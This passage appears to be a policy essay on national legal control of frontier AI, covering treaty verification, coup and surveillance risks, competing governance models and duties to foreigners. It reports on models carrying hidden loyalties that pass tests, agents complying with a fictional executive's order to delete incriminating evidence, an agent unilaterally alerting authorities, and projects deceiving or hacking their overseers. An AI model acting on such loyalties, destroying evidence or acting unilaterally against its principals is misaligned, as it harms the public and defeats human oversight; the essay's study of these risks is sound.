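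The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a precedent. It requires its members to apply its bans to their own citizens and companies through national law. The United States joined in 1997, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until 1998, and international inspections of American commercial plants began only in 2000. The same law lets the president refuse an inspection he thinks would threaten national security. The treaty therefore needed national control to reach private companies, even though that control gave the president a way to obstruct it.

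A treaty on AI would need several things that national control does not supply.

| What a treaty needs | What national control provides | What governments must add |
|---|---|---|
| A shared limit | The power to enforce one at home | Agreement on what to limit and how to measure it |
| Verification | Chip records, inspectors and test results | Access for foreign inspectors, or instruments that both sides trust |
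| A response to cheating | Penalties for companies that cheat | Consequences for a government that cheats |
| Wide membership | Nothing | A reason for other countries to join, such as access to chips |

The limit may be the hardest part. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* summarises an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that nobody can measure the frontier. Governments could instead limit computing power, which is easier to count, but developers would then look for ways to build better models with less of it. Belfield acknowledges that his plan has the same weakness, because it assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power.

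Verification is difficult because an inspection must show that a state is keeping its promise without exposing its military secrets. Belfield describes a technique that might do both, in which an inspector sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the inspector learns nothing about what it is computing.

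The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has published a plan that would add both a limit and verification. The United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years and check each other for cheating. Albergotti thinks the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale because it requires political leaders to set aside their own interests. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the payoffs, leaders could accept such a pause out of self-interest, but only if they also believed that racing alone was dangerous.

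National control can make a treaty more or less likely, depending on the kind of control. Public licensing rules, chip records and civilian inspectors help foreign governments believe a promise of restraint, which raises p in the formula. If a government instead moves its laboratories into secret military programmes, foreign governments can see less, and p falls. The government can also more easily turn a technical lead into military power, which raises x, the value it expects from racing alone.

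The United States had some of both kinds by December 2026. Congress was considering bills that would create public rules and outside assessments. But the administration's framework for reviewing frontier models was secret, so neither Chinese officials nor American voters could find out what American developers had to do.

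## The objection that national control concentrates power

A government that can bind its AI developers can keep a promise to a foreign rival, but it could also use their models against its own citizens. Critics point out that even very powerful leaders have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and that AI may end this dependence.

In March 1920, mutinous troops occupied Berlin and made a nationalist politician, Wolfgang Kapp, head of the German government. Most senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's transport, gas and electricity. Kapp gave up after about four days, although nobody had defeated his soldiers. If obedient AI systems had been running the ministries, the bank and the power stations, he might have been able to stay in power without those people's cooperation, as long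 as he had access to the systems.

According to this objection, rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, but AI can replace those people, so whoever commands the AI can act without their consent. National control gives the executive that command, which makes a dictatorship easier to establish.

Rulers' need for other people's cooperation has been an uneven safeguard. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers held back from removing legislators from parliament, and the legislators voted within hours to end it. But many dictators have found all the police and clerks they needed. AI can't yet replace soldiers, but it is much closer to replacing the analysts who choose whom to investigate and the officials who decide who gets a permit, because those analysts and officials work at computers.

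The claim about the executive is the most doubtful. An agency that licenses models can keep one off the market, but this does not give the president AI workers. A president gets those by buying them, building them or ordering a company to supply them, and the government can buy them without a licensing law. The objection is therefore much stronger against state command and ownership than against the power to block a model.

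Even a veto can concentrate power if officials use a model while keeping it from everyone else. For example, if a review under the federal framework took months, security agencies could have the country's best hacking model during that time while hospitals had only last year's. A law could prevent this by letting testers examine the model but forbidding other agencies to use it before its release.

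### How AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a few people seize power, even in an established democracy. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup.

Leaders could replace their staff with AI that obeys only them. Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that soldiers must refuse illegal orders, and that officials would probably question a doubtful order for mass surveillance and work slowly on it. Leaders may come to expect AI to carry out any order, just as they expect a gun to fire. They could replace staff openly, because AI workers would be cheaper and faster, and each replacement could look sensible by itself.

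Someone who helps train a model could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but secretly serves that person. Ministries and armies might then buy it without knowing. Developers increasingly use AI to build new models, so the loyalty could pass from one model to the next. The person responsible could be a company executive, an official or a foreign spy, so this threatens elected leaders as well as citizens.

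Finally, a small group could have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's, which could let it plan, hack and persuade better than the people trying to stop it. Davidson thinks companies may come to keep their best systems for their own research, leaving a few hundred or a few thousand people in control of them. Outsiders cannot see improvements in algorithms the way they can see new data centres being built.

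State command over AI would make obedient AI workforces and exclusive access to AI more dangerous. But a state with no authority over its AI laboratories could not check their models for hidden loyalties, and would have to trust whatever the companies had trained into those models.

### The cost of watching every camera

Surveillance, for example, once needed many people's cooperation. Dwarkesh Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast what it would cost to have AI watch every security camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, with a model processing one frame from each every ten seconds. A frame takes about 1,000 tokens, the units into which a model divides text and images, and a good open model costs 10 cents per million tokens.

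A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so each camera supplies 3,153,600 frames. The yearly cost is

100,000,000 × 3,153,600 × 1,000 × ($0.10 / 1,000,000) ≈ $31.5 billion

Patel's figure of about $30 billion is therefore correct on his assumptions, and comes to $315 per camera.

The estimate covers only what the model reads. If the model also wrote a 20-token note on every frame, at 40 cents per million tokens, the notes would add about $2.5 billion. Collecting the pictures would be a bigger problem, because shops, offices and households own many of the cameras and the government would have to persuade or force them to share the footage. But software could save a lot of money on places like empty car parks by skipping frames in which nothing had moved.

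Patel also assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, which would bring the bill down to about $3 million by 2030. If the price fell only threefold a year, the bill would be about $390 million, which is still small for a national government. A government could also start with one city, where watching 10,000 cameras would cost $3.15 million a year at the 2026 price.

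Human watchers would cost far more. If one person could follow 20 screens, the government would need five million people on duty at any moment, or 21 million working 40-hour weeks. That is more than a tenth of the American workforce, and some of the watchers would refuse or talk to journalists. An AI system might need only a small technical team.

The law on cameras is as patchy as the law on location data. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police programme that had photographed most of the city from aeroplanes, because the pictures let the police reconstruct people's movements. The same reasoning might apply to a national camera network, but the judges split eight to seven, and the flights had ended before they ruled. An "any lawful use" clause would therefore give people little protection from such a network.

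Patel doubts that AI companies can fill this gap by refusing to help. He expects open models to be good enough to take notes on a camera feed by 2028, and the government could run one of those instead. He wants a national law against mass surveillance with AI, which would control the government's own use of AI. He still opposes a state takeover of development, because he sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do it better than private companies.

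### One project or several laboratories

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, compares one centralised project with several competing ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Hadshar and Davidson also wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with a third author. The table sets out their main comparisons between one project and several.

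| | One Western project | Several Western projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | Less, though teams inside the project may compete | More, though regulation can limit it and companies may also compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could widen the American lead, but China might speed up in response | No pooling of chips, and less provocation |
| Theft of weights | Fewer systems to guard and more government help, but a bigger prize for spies | More systems to guard, though the government can require strong security at each |
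| Abuse by leaders | No Western competitor with the expertise to expose it | Competitors can notice it and have a reason to speak |

Forethought gives most weight to the risk that leaders will abuse their power. A single project could have safeguards, such as a rule that many companies may adapt and sell its models. But leaders can reverse such a rule, whereas competing companies have to offer the public good models or lose customers. A single project would also work more closely with the president, who would not have to divide attention among several projects.

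Having several laboratories instead of one can make an abuse more or less likely, depending on how many of them have to agree to it. Suppose each laboratory independently has a 20% chance of going along with an illegal request. With a single project, officials would have a 20% chance of getting what they want. If there are five laboratories and officials need all of them, because any that refused could expose or resist the plan, the chance that all five agree is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if officials need only one, perhaps to analyse camera footage, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

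Having several laboratories therefore protects much better against a seizure of power than against surveillance. The calculation also depends on the laboratories deciding independently, but a president could pressure all of them at once. Patel points out that the federal government issues permits for new power plants, enforces competition law and has contracts with the large technology companies that AI developers depend on for chips and money.

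Forethought concludes that centralising development is "probably net bad", but is very uncertain. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many other estimates. Someone who thought the risk was much higher, and believed only a single project could protect its weights or stop in time, might reasonably accept more concentrated power.

The authors also think that the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. In one design they like, several companies compete but need a central body's approval to train much more capable AI. This is close to a licensing system, so their case against a single project does not count against national legal control. In another design, a single project trains and tests the basic models, then has to share versions near the frontier with private companies that adapt and sell them.

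Even without a government plan, a company could also become the only serious developer by using AI to improve its AI faster than others can. To prevent this, Forethought suggests making the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. The rule would limit the leader's advantage, but thieves could then steal a powerful model from any of the buyers.

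### The cases for markets and for plurality

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, opposes both full state ownership of AI companies and deals that give the government shares in them. He argues that markets reveal what works by letting many firms try different things, and that officials responsible for an industry are prone to regulatory capture. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and prices. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to run it, decided it was beyond reform and helped Congress abolish it.

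Thierer also fears for free speech. The Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and he expects similar pressure on what AI models tell people. He adds that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their reporting of the war with Iran.

The government does not own those broadcasters, so a ban on public ownership would not prevent this kind of pressure. Clear criteria and a right of appeal would do more. Thierer himself suggests broad taxes and generally applicable regulations as alternatives to ownership, which leaves room for some national control. The airline case also supports him, because Congress corrected its mistake but took 40 years to start.

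In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) worries as much about companies as about governments. A frontier company trains the model, controls the computers it runs on and can change the terms of use at will, while users cannot take their accumulated history to a competitor. Stanger compares this with the East India Company, a private firm that taxed and judged millions of people in the 18th century before the British government took over. She also criticises the secret federal framework for frontier models, and argues that a democracy cannot beat China at centralisation, because an authoritarian state faces no political consequences at home for centralising.

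Stanger would require proof of identity to use the most dangerous capabilities and leave the rest open. Users could move their data between providers, and operators could prove what software they were running without reading anyone's conversations. Libraries and other local institutions would run their own AI systems. A county historical society's system, for example, would answer questions from local records, show the box and folder where it found each answer, and shut down after three years unless the society's board renewed it. She estimates the full network would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years.

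Such a network would give citizens sources of information that no president or company could quietly alter all at once. But it would do little to restrain a security agency with a frontier model, since nobody can escape surveillance by changing providers. A national authority would also have to decide which capabilities were dangerous enough to require proof of identity.

### Power in private hands

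Defenders of national control reply that private development also concentrates power, and that citizens have fewer checks on a chief executive than on a president. No legislature approves a chief executive's budget, and citizens cannot use freedom of information laws to read her emails. Davidson agrees that a chief executive could direct millions of AI workers to manipulate politics, or even to attempt something like a coup.

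AI could also help executives hide ordinary crimes. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports tests in which a fictional chief executive gave AI agents illegal instructions, with ten runs per model. Amazon's Nova 2 complied every time, and usually just issued the command to delete incriminating messages. DeepSeek v3.2 refused once and Grok-4 half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 always refused. An executive who wanted to cover up a crime could choose a more obedient model, which is much easier than finding an entire staff willing to help.

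The reply is limited because, as Patel notes, AI adds to whatever power its owner already has, and a government starts with an army, police and prisons. A state that commanded all frontier AI would therefore be more dangerous than one company among several. The comparison changes if a company is far ahead of its competitors and no regulator can inspect it. A private developer and a public regulator can at least expose each other's abuses, as long as neither completely controls the other.

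### Dividing authority over models

A government can reduce the danger by making sure that nobody can both command a powerful model and change it. For instance, the army might give a model its tasks, while only a separate body could retrain it, and only with the approval of officials from two institutions. Independent teams could search the model's training data and test it for hidden loyalties. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separating the people who measure a government project's risks from those who manage those risks. She also wants the project to prepare for an internal power grab. For example, it could decide in advance who would cut off the director's access if he tried to retrain the model in secret.

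Requiring several people to agree works well against a general, a company executive or an engineer who acts alone. It fails if one person can dismiss all of them, and the White House has already removed one director of the American testing centre. Officials with fixed terms, chosen by different branches of government, would be harder to replace.

Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring the checks on it once it became powerful enough. Formal rules alone would not stop it, so Congress, the courts and competing laboratories would probably need AI of similar ability to the project's, so that it could not easily deceive or hack them.

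### AI that refuses illegal orders

The fear that AI will replace human cooperation assumes that AI will obey anyone who commands it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break important laws, such as the constitution and core criminal law. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so helps its boss.

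They give the example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine to protect his sight. He insults a guard, so the warden forges a doctor's note to make the pharmacist stop the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute covers only a "person", the agent deceived the medical staff, and the state itself may be immune. An AI warden also has no career to lose and cannot go to prison.

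*Law-Following AI* relies mainly on checks before an agent starts work. The government would test its agents and use only those that reliably followed the law for sensitive jobs. Congress could also declare official acts by untested agents void, or require government AI to run on chips that accept only certified agents. The law has a better claim to bind a government's AI than a company's values do, because elected legislators wrote it and courts can settle disputes about it.

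Tests suggest that developers can produce such refusals but that buyers cannot assume them. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as purchasing assistants that had to obey a regulation. Compliance differed by 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions. Some models treated the rule as binding however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the wording did not sound like a command. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply, so a government would have to test each agent in its actual job.

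There is less evidence about the orders that matter most. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found hardly any published work testing language models against the laws of war, apart from one paper that gave models unlawful targeting orders.

Congress would also have to write legal duties for AI agents and decide how many to impose. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) notes that existing laws place duties on persons, so an AI agent told to follow the law has no legal duties of its own to follow. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. This is a reason to start with duties that cover the most serious offences.

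Somebody must then interpret those duties. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If AI agents accept them, the president's lawyers can make an illegal order look legal, but if the agents follow their own reading, software may overrule an elected leader. The agents could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. A single judge's ruling might also change the behaviour of all the government's AI agents at once. *Law-Following AI* suggests giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

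Refusals work best against an official who gives a plainly illegal order and cannot alter the model. They do not stop lawful abuse. A law-following agent might monitor all 100 million cameras if no law forbade it. Refusals also fail against someone who has the weights and can train them away.

Law-following agents could even benefit a bad government, since in a dictatorship they would help to enforce the dictator's laws. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models already refuse to help people evade unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. An elected leader with a compliant legislature could gradually produce the same result by changing the law first.

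Patel also warns that officials could deny a model a licence as an "autonomy risk" because it refuses their orders. The appeals court's ruling in the Pentagon dispute may already let the government exclude a supplier on similar grounds. Congress would need to state that a refusal to break the law is never a reason to reject a model.

### Legislators, judges and records

Legislators and judges can check an abuse only if they find out about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would watch them. Another court, which met in secret and usually heard only the government's side, had approved the mass collection of phone records. Since 2015 that court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue on important questions.

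Congress could give similar outsiders access to the government's AI systems. It could also let committee members from both parties read the systems' instructions and have their own experts test the systems. These rights would be most useful when the opposition controlled a chamber or the judges were independent. They would achieve little if the president's party controlled both chambers and preferred not to inspect the systems. Briefing a few members in secret would also leave voters uninformed, as it did in the early atomic programme.

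Speed is another difficulty. Davidson imagines political crises unfolding ten times faster than today, so that a decision that takes a day would in effect take ten days. He proposes that democratic institutions use AI advisers to keep up. A statute could also make the government wait for the courts, for example by ending emergency surveillance after 48 hours unless a judge approves it.

Logs of what officials asked an AI system to do, and what it did, would give investigators evidence that human conspirators try not to leave. An outside body should hold the logs, because an obedient agent may delete incriminating records. The number of records would make abuses hard to find. If an agency ran 100,000 agents and each took one action a minute, they would produce 144 million records a day. If 500 of those records showed an abuse, inspectors who read 1,000 at random would have about a 0.35% chance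 of finding any of the 500.

The inspectors would do much better if the law defined sensitive actions, such as searches for information about judges, journalists or politicians. If there were 10,000 of these a day, including the 500, the inspectors would almost certainly find some of the 500. Logs can therefore deter an official who expects to face a court, but they have much less effect on a leader who expects to control the courts.

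### People who report abuse

Employees who report an abuse need legal protection. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests widening American whistleblower law, which in some cases requires evidence of a "substantial and specific danger". She would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The law should also cover reports of hidden loyalties and political spying, to guard against abuses of power. Staff on secret projects would need someone with the right security clearance, outside their chain of command, to report to.

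This protection works while officials still depend on engineers and analysts who might expose wrongdoing. It weakens as AI takes over the jobs of these staff, because fewer people are left to report what they see. AI agents could report some crimes, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities about the fictional chief executive. But an agent may misunderstand what it sees, and a leader planning a crime would choose an agent that wouldn't report it.

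A government can also keep people in the posts where a refusal matters most. The law could require a human officer to approve every arrest, every order to open fire and every search of a citizen's private records, and bar the government from dismissing officers who refused an illegal request. The government would work more slowly and spend more on salaries. The officers would also need enough time and information to understand what they were approving.

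## The people whom national control leaves out

Courts, legislators and reluctant officials can protect a country's citizens from abuses of AI, but they do much less for people abroad. About 4.2% of humanity lives in the United States, so even if American democracy worked perfectly, 23 of every 24 people would have no vote on how American companies develop AI.

This matters most when one country gets a model's benefits but other countries share its risks. Suppose Americans would gain $100 billion from releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing a worldwide disaster costing $100 trillion. If the damage fell evenly on everyone, Americans would bear 4.2% of the $1 trillion expected cost, or $42 billion, so American voters who thought only of themselves would approve the release. People in other countries would bear the other $958 billion and could not vote against it.

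### A vote for everyone affected

Many democratic theorists believe that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces this idea to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian. Robert Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but noticed that it had awkward consequences. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to his country.

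The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle cannot cover only the people whom a decision actually affects. Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to license a model. If it refuses, the decision affects mainly the developer and its customers. If it agrees, the model may put people out of work or cause accidents anywhere in the world. Nobody can know whom the decision will affect until the legislature has made it, so this reading of the principle cannot settle who should take part in making it.

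Goodin included everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of "any possible question that might possibly appear on ..." (quoted in Song 2012, *The boundary problem in democratic theory*). Taken literally, this gives practically everyone in the world a vote on everything, including a village's parking rules.

Weighting votes by what each person has at stake would not shrink the electorate much. Song points out that an American trade decision can affect the basic interests of many Latin Americans but only minor interests of many Americans, so the Latin Americans would get the larger say. By the same reasoning, a call-centre worker in Manila might deserve more votes on a customer-service model than an American who would save a few dollars because of it.

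*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that arguments for global democracy do not adequately specify what is wrong with being affected. An American model could take customers from a translator in Lisbon, and it could also escape from a test and destroy a Lisbon hospital's records. The model would affect both, but only the hospital would clearly have been wronged, since translators have always faced competition. If the wrong is the damage and not the lack of a vote, the remedy may be a ban or compensation.

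Goodin makes a more workable proposal in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024). He argues that voting with one's neighbours made sense when people had most of their frequent and important dealings with them, but that states now affect many people far away. He would let villages keep deciding local matters such as parking, but add a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which outsiders could vote on matters that affect them.

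Goodin thinks that one vote per person is fair if a body decides many kinds of questions, because someone with little at stake in one will have more at stake in another. A body that governed only AI might not meet this condition. People would have similar stakes if its main job was to prevent a catastrophe that could kill anyone, but their stakes would differ a lot if it also decided which jobs companies could automate.

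### The case for a bounded people

Song replies that citizens of a democracy need equal rights as well as votes, and enough money, time and information to use those rights. They also need enough trust in each other to compromise and to pay taxes that help strangers. A state has courts that can enforce the rights, citizens who stay together long enough to develop some trust, and representatives who know whom they must answer to. If every decision had its own electorate, people would probably spend most of their effort arguing about who could vote. A world state would have a fixed electorate, but Song fears that it would dilute each person's voice and could become a global tyranny.

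In *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, Rodin (2025) also defends a bounded people. On this view, a state's rule is legitimate if it satisfies the state's own citizens, and if the state also had to justify its rule to everyone else, the question of its legitimacy would never be settled.

These are good reasons not to assemble a new electorate for each AI model. They count less against a permanent body like the one Goodin proposes. Citizens of 27 countries already elect the European Parliament, though turnout was only about 50% in 2024. These arguments also don't show that a state may treat outsiders as it likes. A legislature can have full democratic authority at home and still let a factory poison a river that flows into the next country. Song would keep the all-affected principle as a supplement, for example to support voting rights for foreign residents.

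### Shares open to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that outsiders invest in AI development instead of voting on it. One or more companies would develop AI under the law of a host state, probably the United States, and sell shares to people and governments everywhere. Even rival governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

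The host government would promise not to nationalise a company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The Sanders bill would break the spirit of such a promise, because it would halve every existing owner's percentage of the company. A company could make the promise harder to break by putting some of its data centres abroad. Bostrom also suggests remote switches that would let a group of foreign governments shut down the American data centres if enough of those governments agreed that the United States had broken the promise.

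Bostrom argues that this would be more equal than an American state project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure that runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). To calculate it, line up all the people in the world from the least influential to the most, and plot the share of total influence that each bottom fraction of them holds. If B is the area under this curve, the Gini coefficient is

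G = 1 − 2B

If Americans hold all the influence equally, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B is 0.021 and

G = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958

This matches Bostrom's figure of about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. He starts from a published figure of 0.89 for wealth and raises it because rich people own a larger part of the world's shares than of its wealth. The richest 1% of Americans, for instance, own about 35% of the country's wealth but 54% of its publicly traded shares. The standard databases do not measure the worldwide figure precisely, so the gap between the two models is partly a guess.

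### What the comparison shows

When a fraction p of humanity holds all the influence equally, the Gini coefficient reduces to G = 1 − p, so it depends only on the host country's share of the world's population. It would be 0.999 for a Swiss project and about 0.82 for an Indian one, well below Bostrom's estimate for the stock market. But a nurse in Ghana would have no vote in either project, so the coefficient is a poor guide to what people outside the host country would gain.

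Shares would help the nurse only if she or someone acting for her could afford them. An American with $500,000 in shares would have 5,000 times as many votes as a Ghanaian with $100, even if AI threatened only the Ghanaian's job. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but points out that they would have even less in an American state project. He adds that charities and governments could buy shares for them, and that taxes on profits and dividends would spread the money further.

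Many shareholders also never cast their own votes. Bostrom cites an estimate that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in the largest American companies. He compares them to elected representatives, but a saver who dislikes how a fund votes can usually only move her money, not vote the manager out.

In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000. If a company issued 99 million one-vote shares and gave its founders one million 1,000-vote shares, the founders would own 1% of the company and cast 91% of the votes. If the remaining votes were distributed like share ownership worldwide, the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.99, which is more unequal than for the American state project. Bostrom says that his numbers are only illustrations and that voting rights should ideally be widespread, but he notes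 that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, although anyone can buy shares in both.

Foreign shareholders would also remain subject to the host government's decisions. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar had invested in Anthropic before June 2026, but citizens of both countries still lost access to Fable 5 that month. A promise not to seize the company would not have helped, because the government cut off their access to the product without taking the investors' shares.

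Bostrom would let the host state keep this power because it might need to block an unsafe model. His proposal therefore combines national legal control with foreign ownership. His calculation gives some reason to prefer this arrangement to nationalisation, at least for sharing out profits, but no reason to oppose a licensing law.

### A jointly owned body

Governments could instead own the developer together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, models this arrangement on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in 1964, and its network covered every continent by 1969.

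Countries had votes in proportion to their use of the network, so the United States began with 60.1%, and the rules kept it above half. But fourteen kinds of important decision required American approval plus another 12.5% of the votes, which the United States could get only with some European support. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In 1973 new rules capped the American share at 40% and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

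The United States kept developing countries out of the first negotiations over Intelsat because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Many joined later and benefited from Intelsat's rules against price discrimination. When competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too. This made rich countries less willing to support Intelsat, and in 2001 it became a private company.

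MacAskill drafted a treaty for an AI version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and eight other founding members would hold 15% between them. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would all have switches that could shut down the data centres. None of the founders is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and MacAskill admits that this is unjust to most of the world. Belfield thinks that an allied project could be more legitimate than one country's, but allies are still a small part of humanity.

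Countries outside the project would share 10% of its equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population, as long as they did not train frontier models without permission. If about 195 countries qualified, Ghana, with 35 million people, would get roughly 0.047% of the project's equity. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year in profit, Ghana would receive about $470 million, or $13 per person. Under Bostrom's model, a Ghanaian would need to own about $270 of shares to earn as much, assuming shares cost 20 times their yearly profit.

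Ghana would also get limited access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. But only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. A country that trained frontier models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. This rule would have little effect on Ghana today but would seriously restrict India.

Developing countries have less bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites, because an American company can train a frontier model without anything from a country such as Ghana. A global satellite network needed ground stations in developing countries, and those countries had equal votes in the body that allocated radio frequencies.

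### Duties to outsiders

A country could also keep control of AI while accepting legal duties to people abroad. The most useful might be a duty to count foreign harm when deciding whether to allow a release. For the model that could cause a $100 trillion disaster, officials would then have to compare a gain of $100 billion with the full expected cost of $1 trillion. They would refuse the release, even though foreigners would have no vote in the decision.

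Outsiders could also have a right to be heard. Fung and Gray list several forms of influence short of a vote, including the right to speak in a public debate. The political theorist David Miller has suggested that people whom a foreign government may coerce should be able to send representatives to speak to its legislature before it decides. The Espoo Convention of 1991 does something similar for the environment. A member state that plans a project likely to cause serious harm across a border must notify the affected country and let its public comment, but the state planning the project still makes the final decision. Song doubts a hearing would satisfy anyone who believes a state must justify its coercion democratically to everyone it coerces.

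Other duties could deal with problems that have already occurred. A government could promise foreign users notice before it cuts them off, except in an emergency, and could tell other governments promptly when a model escapes. It could also let foreigners sue developers in its country for damage.

| Arrangement | What a nurse in Ghana would receive | What say she would have |
|---|---|---|
| National control without duties to outsiders | Whatever products the host allows companies to sell her | None |
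| Bostrom's model | Profits on any shares that she or her pension fund owns | Votes in proportion to those shares, if they carry votes |
| MacAskill's treaty | About $13 a year through her government, on the assumptions above, and limited access to models | None, because Ghana's stake is too small for a board seat |
| National control with duties | Notice of a cut-off, and compensation for harm | A right to be heard |
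| Goodin's higher tier | Whatever its voters decide | One vote among billions |

Legal duties to consider harm abroad would do most to protect people in other countries from a dangerous model, while shares in AI companies or a treaty would do more to give them an income. A host country could combine these measures, for example by licensing companies with foreign shareholders and requiring its regulator to consider harm abroad.

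However, a legislature that created these duties could repeal them, and its members would lose few votes by ignoring a nurse in Ghana. Their voters still have some reason to support the duties. Americans, for example, are outsiders when a Chinese company releases a model, and Chinese officials are more likely to count American deaths if American officials count Chinese ones.
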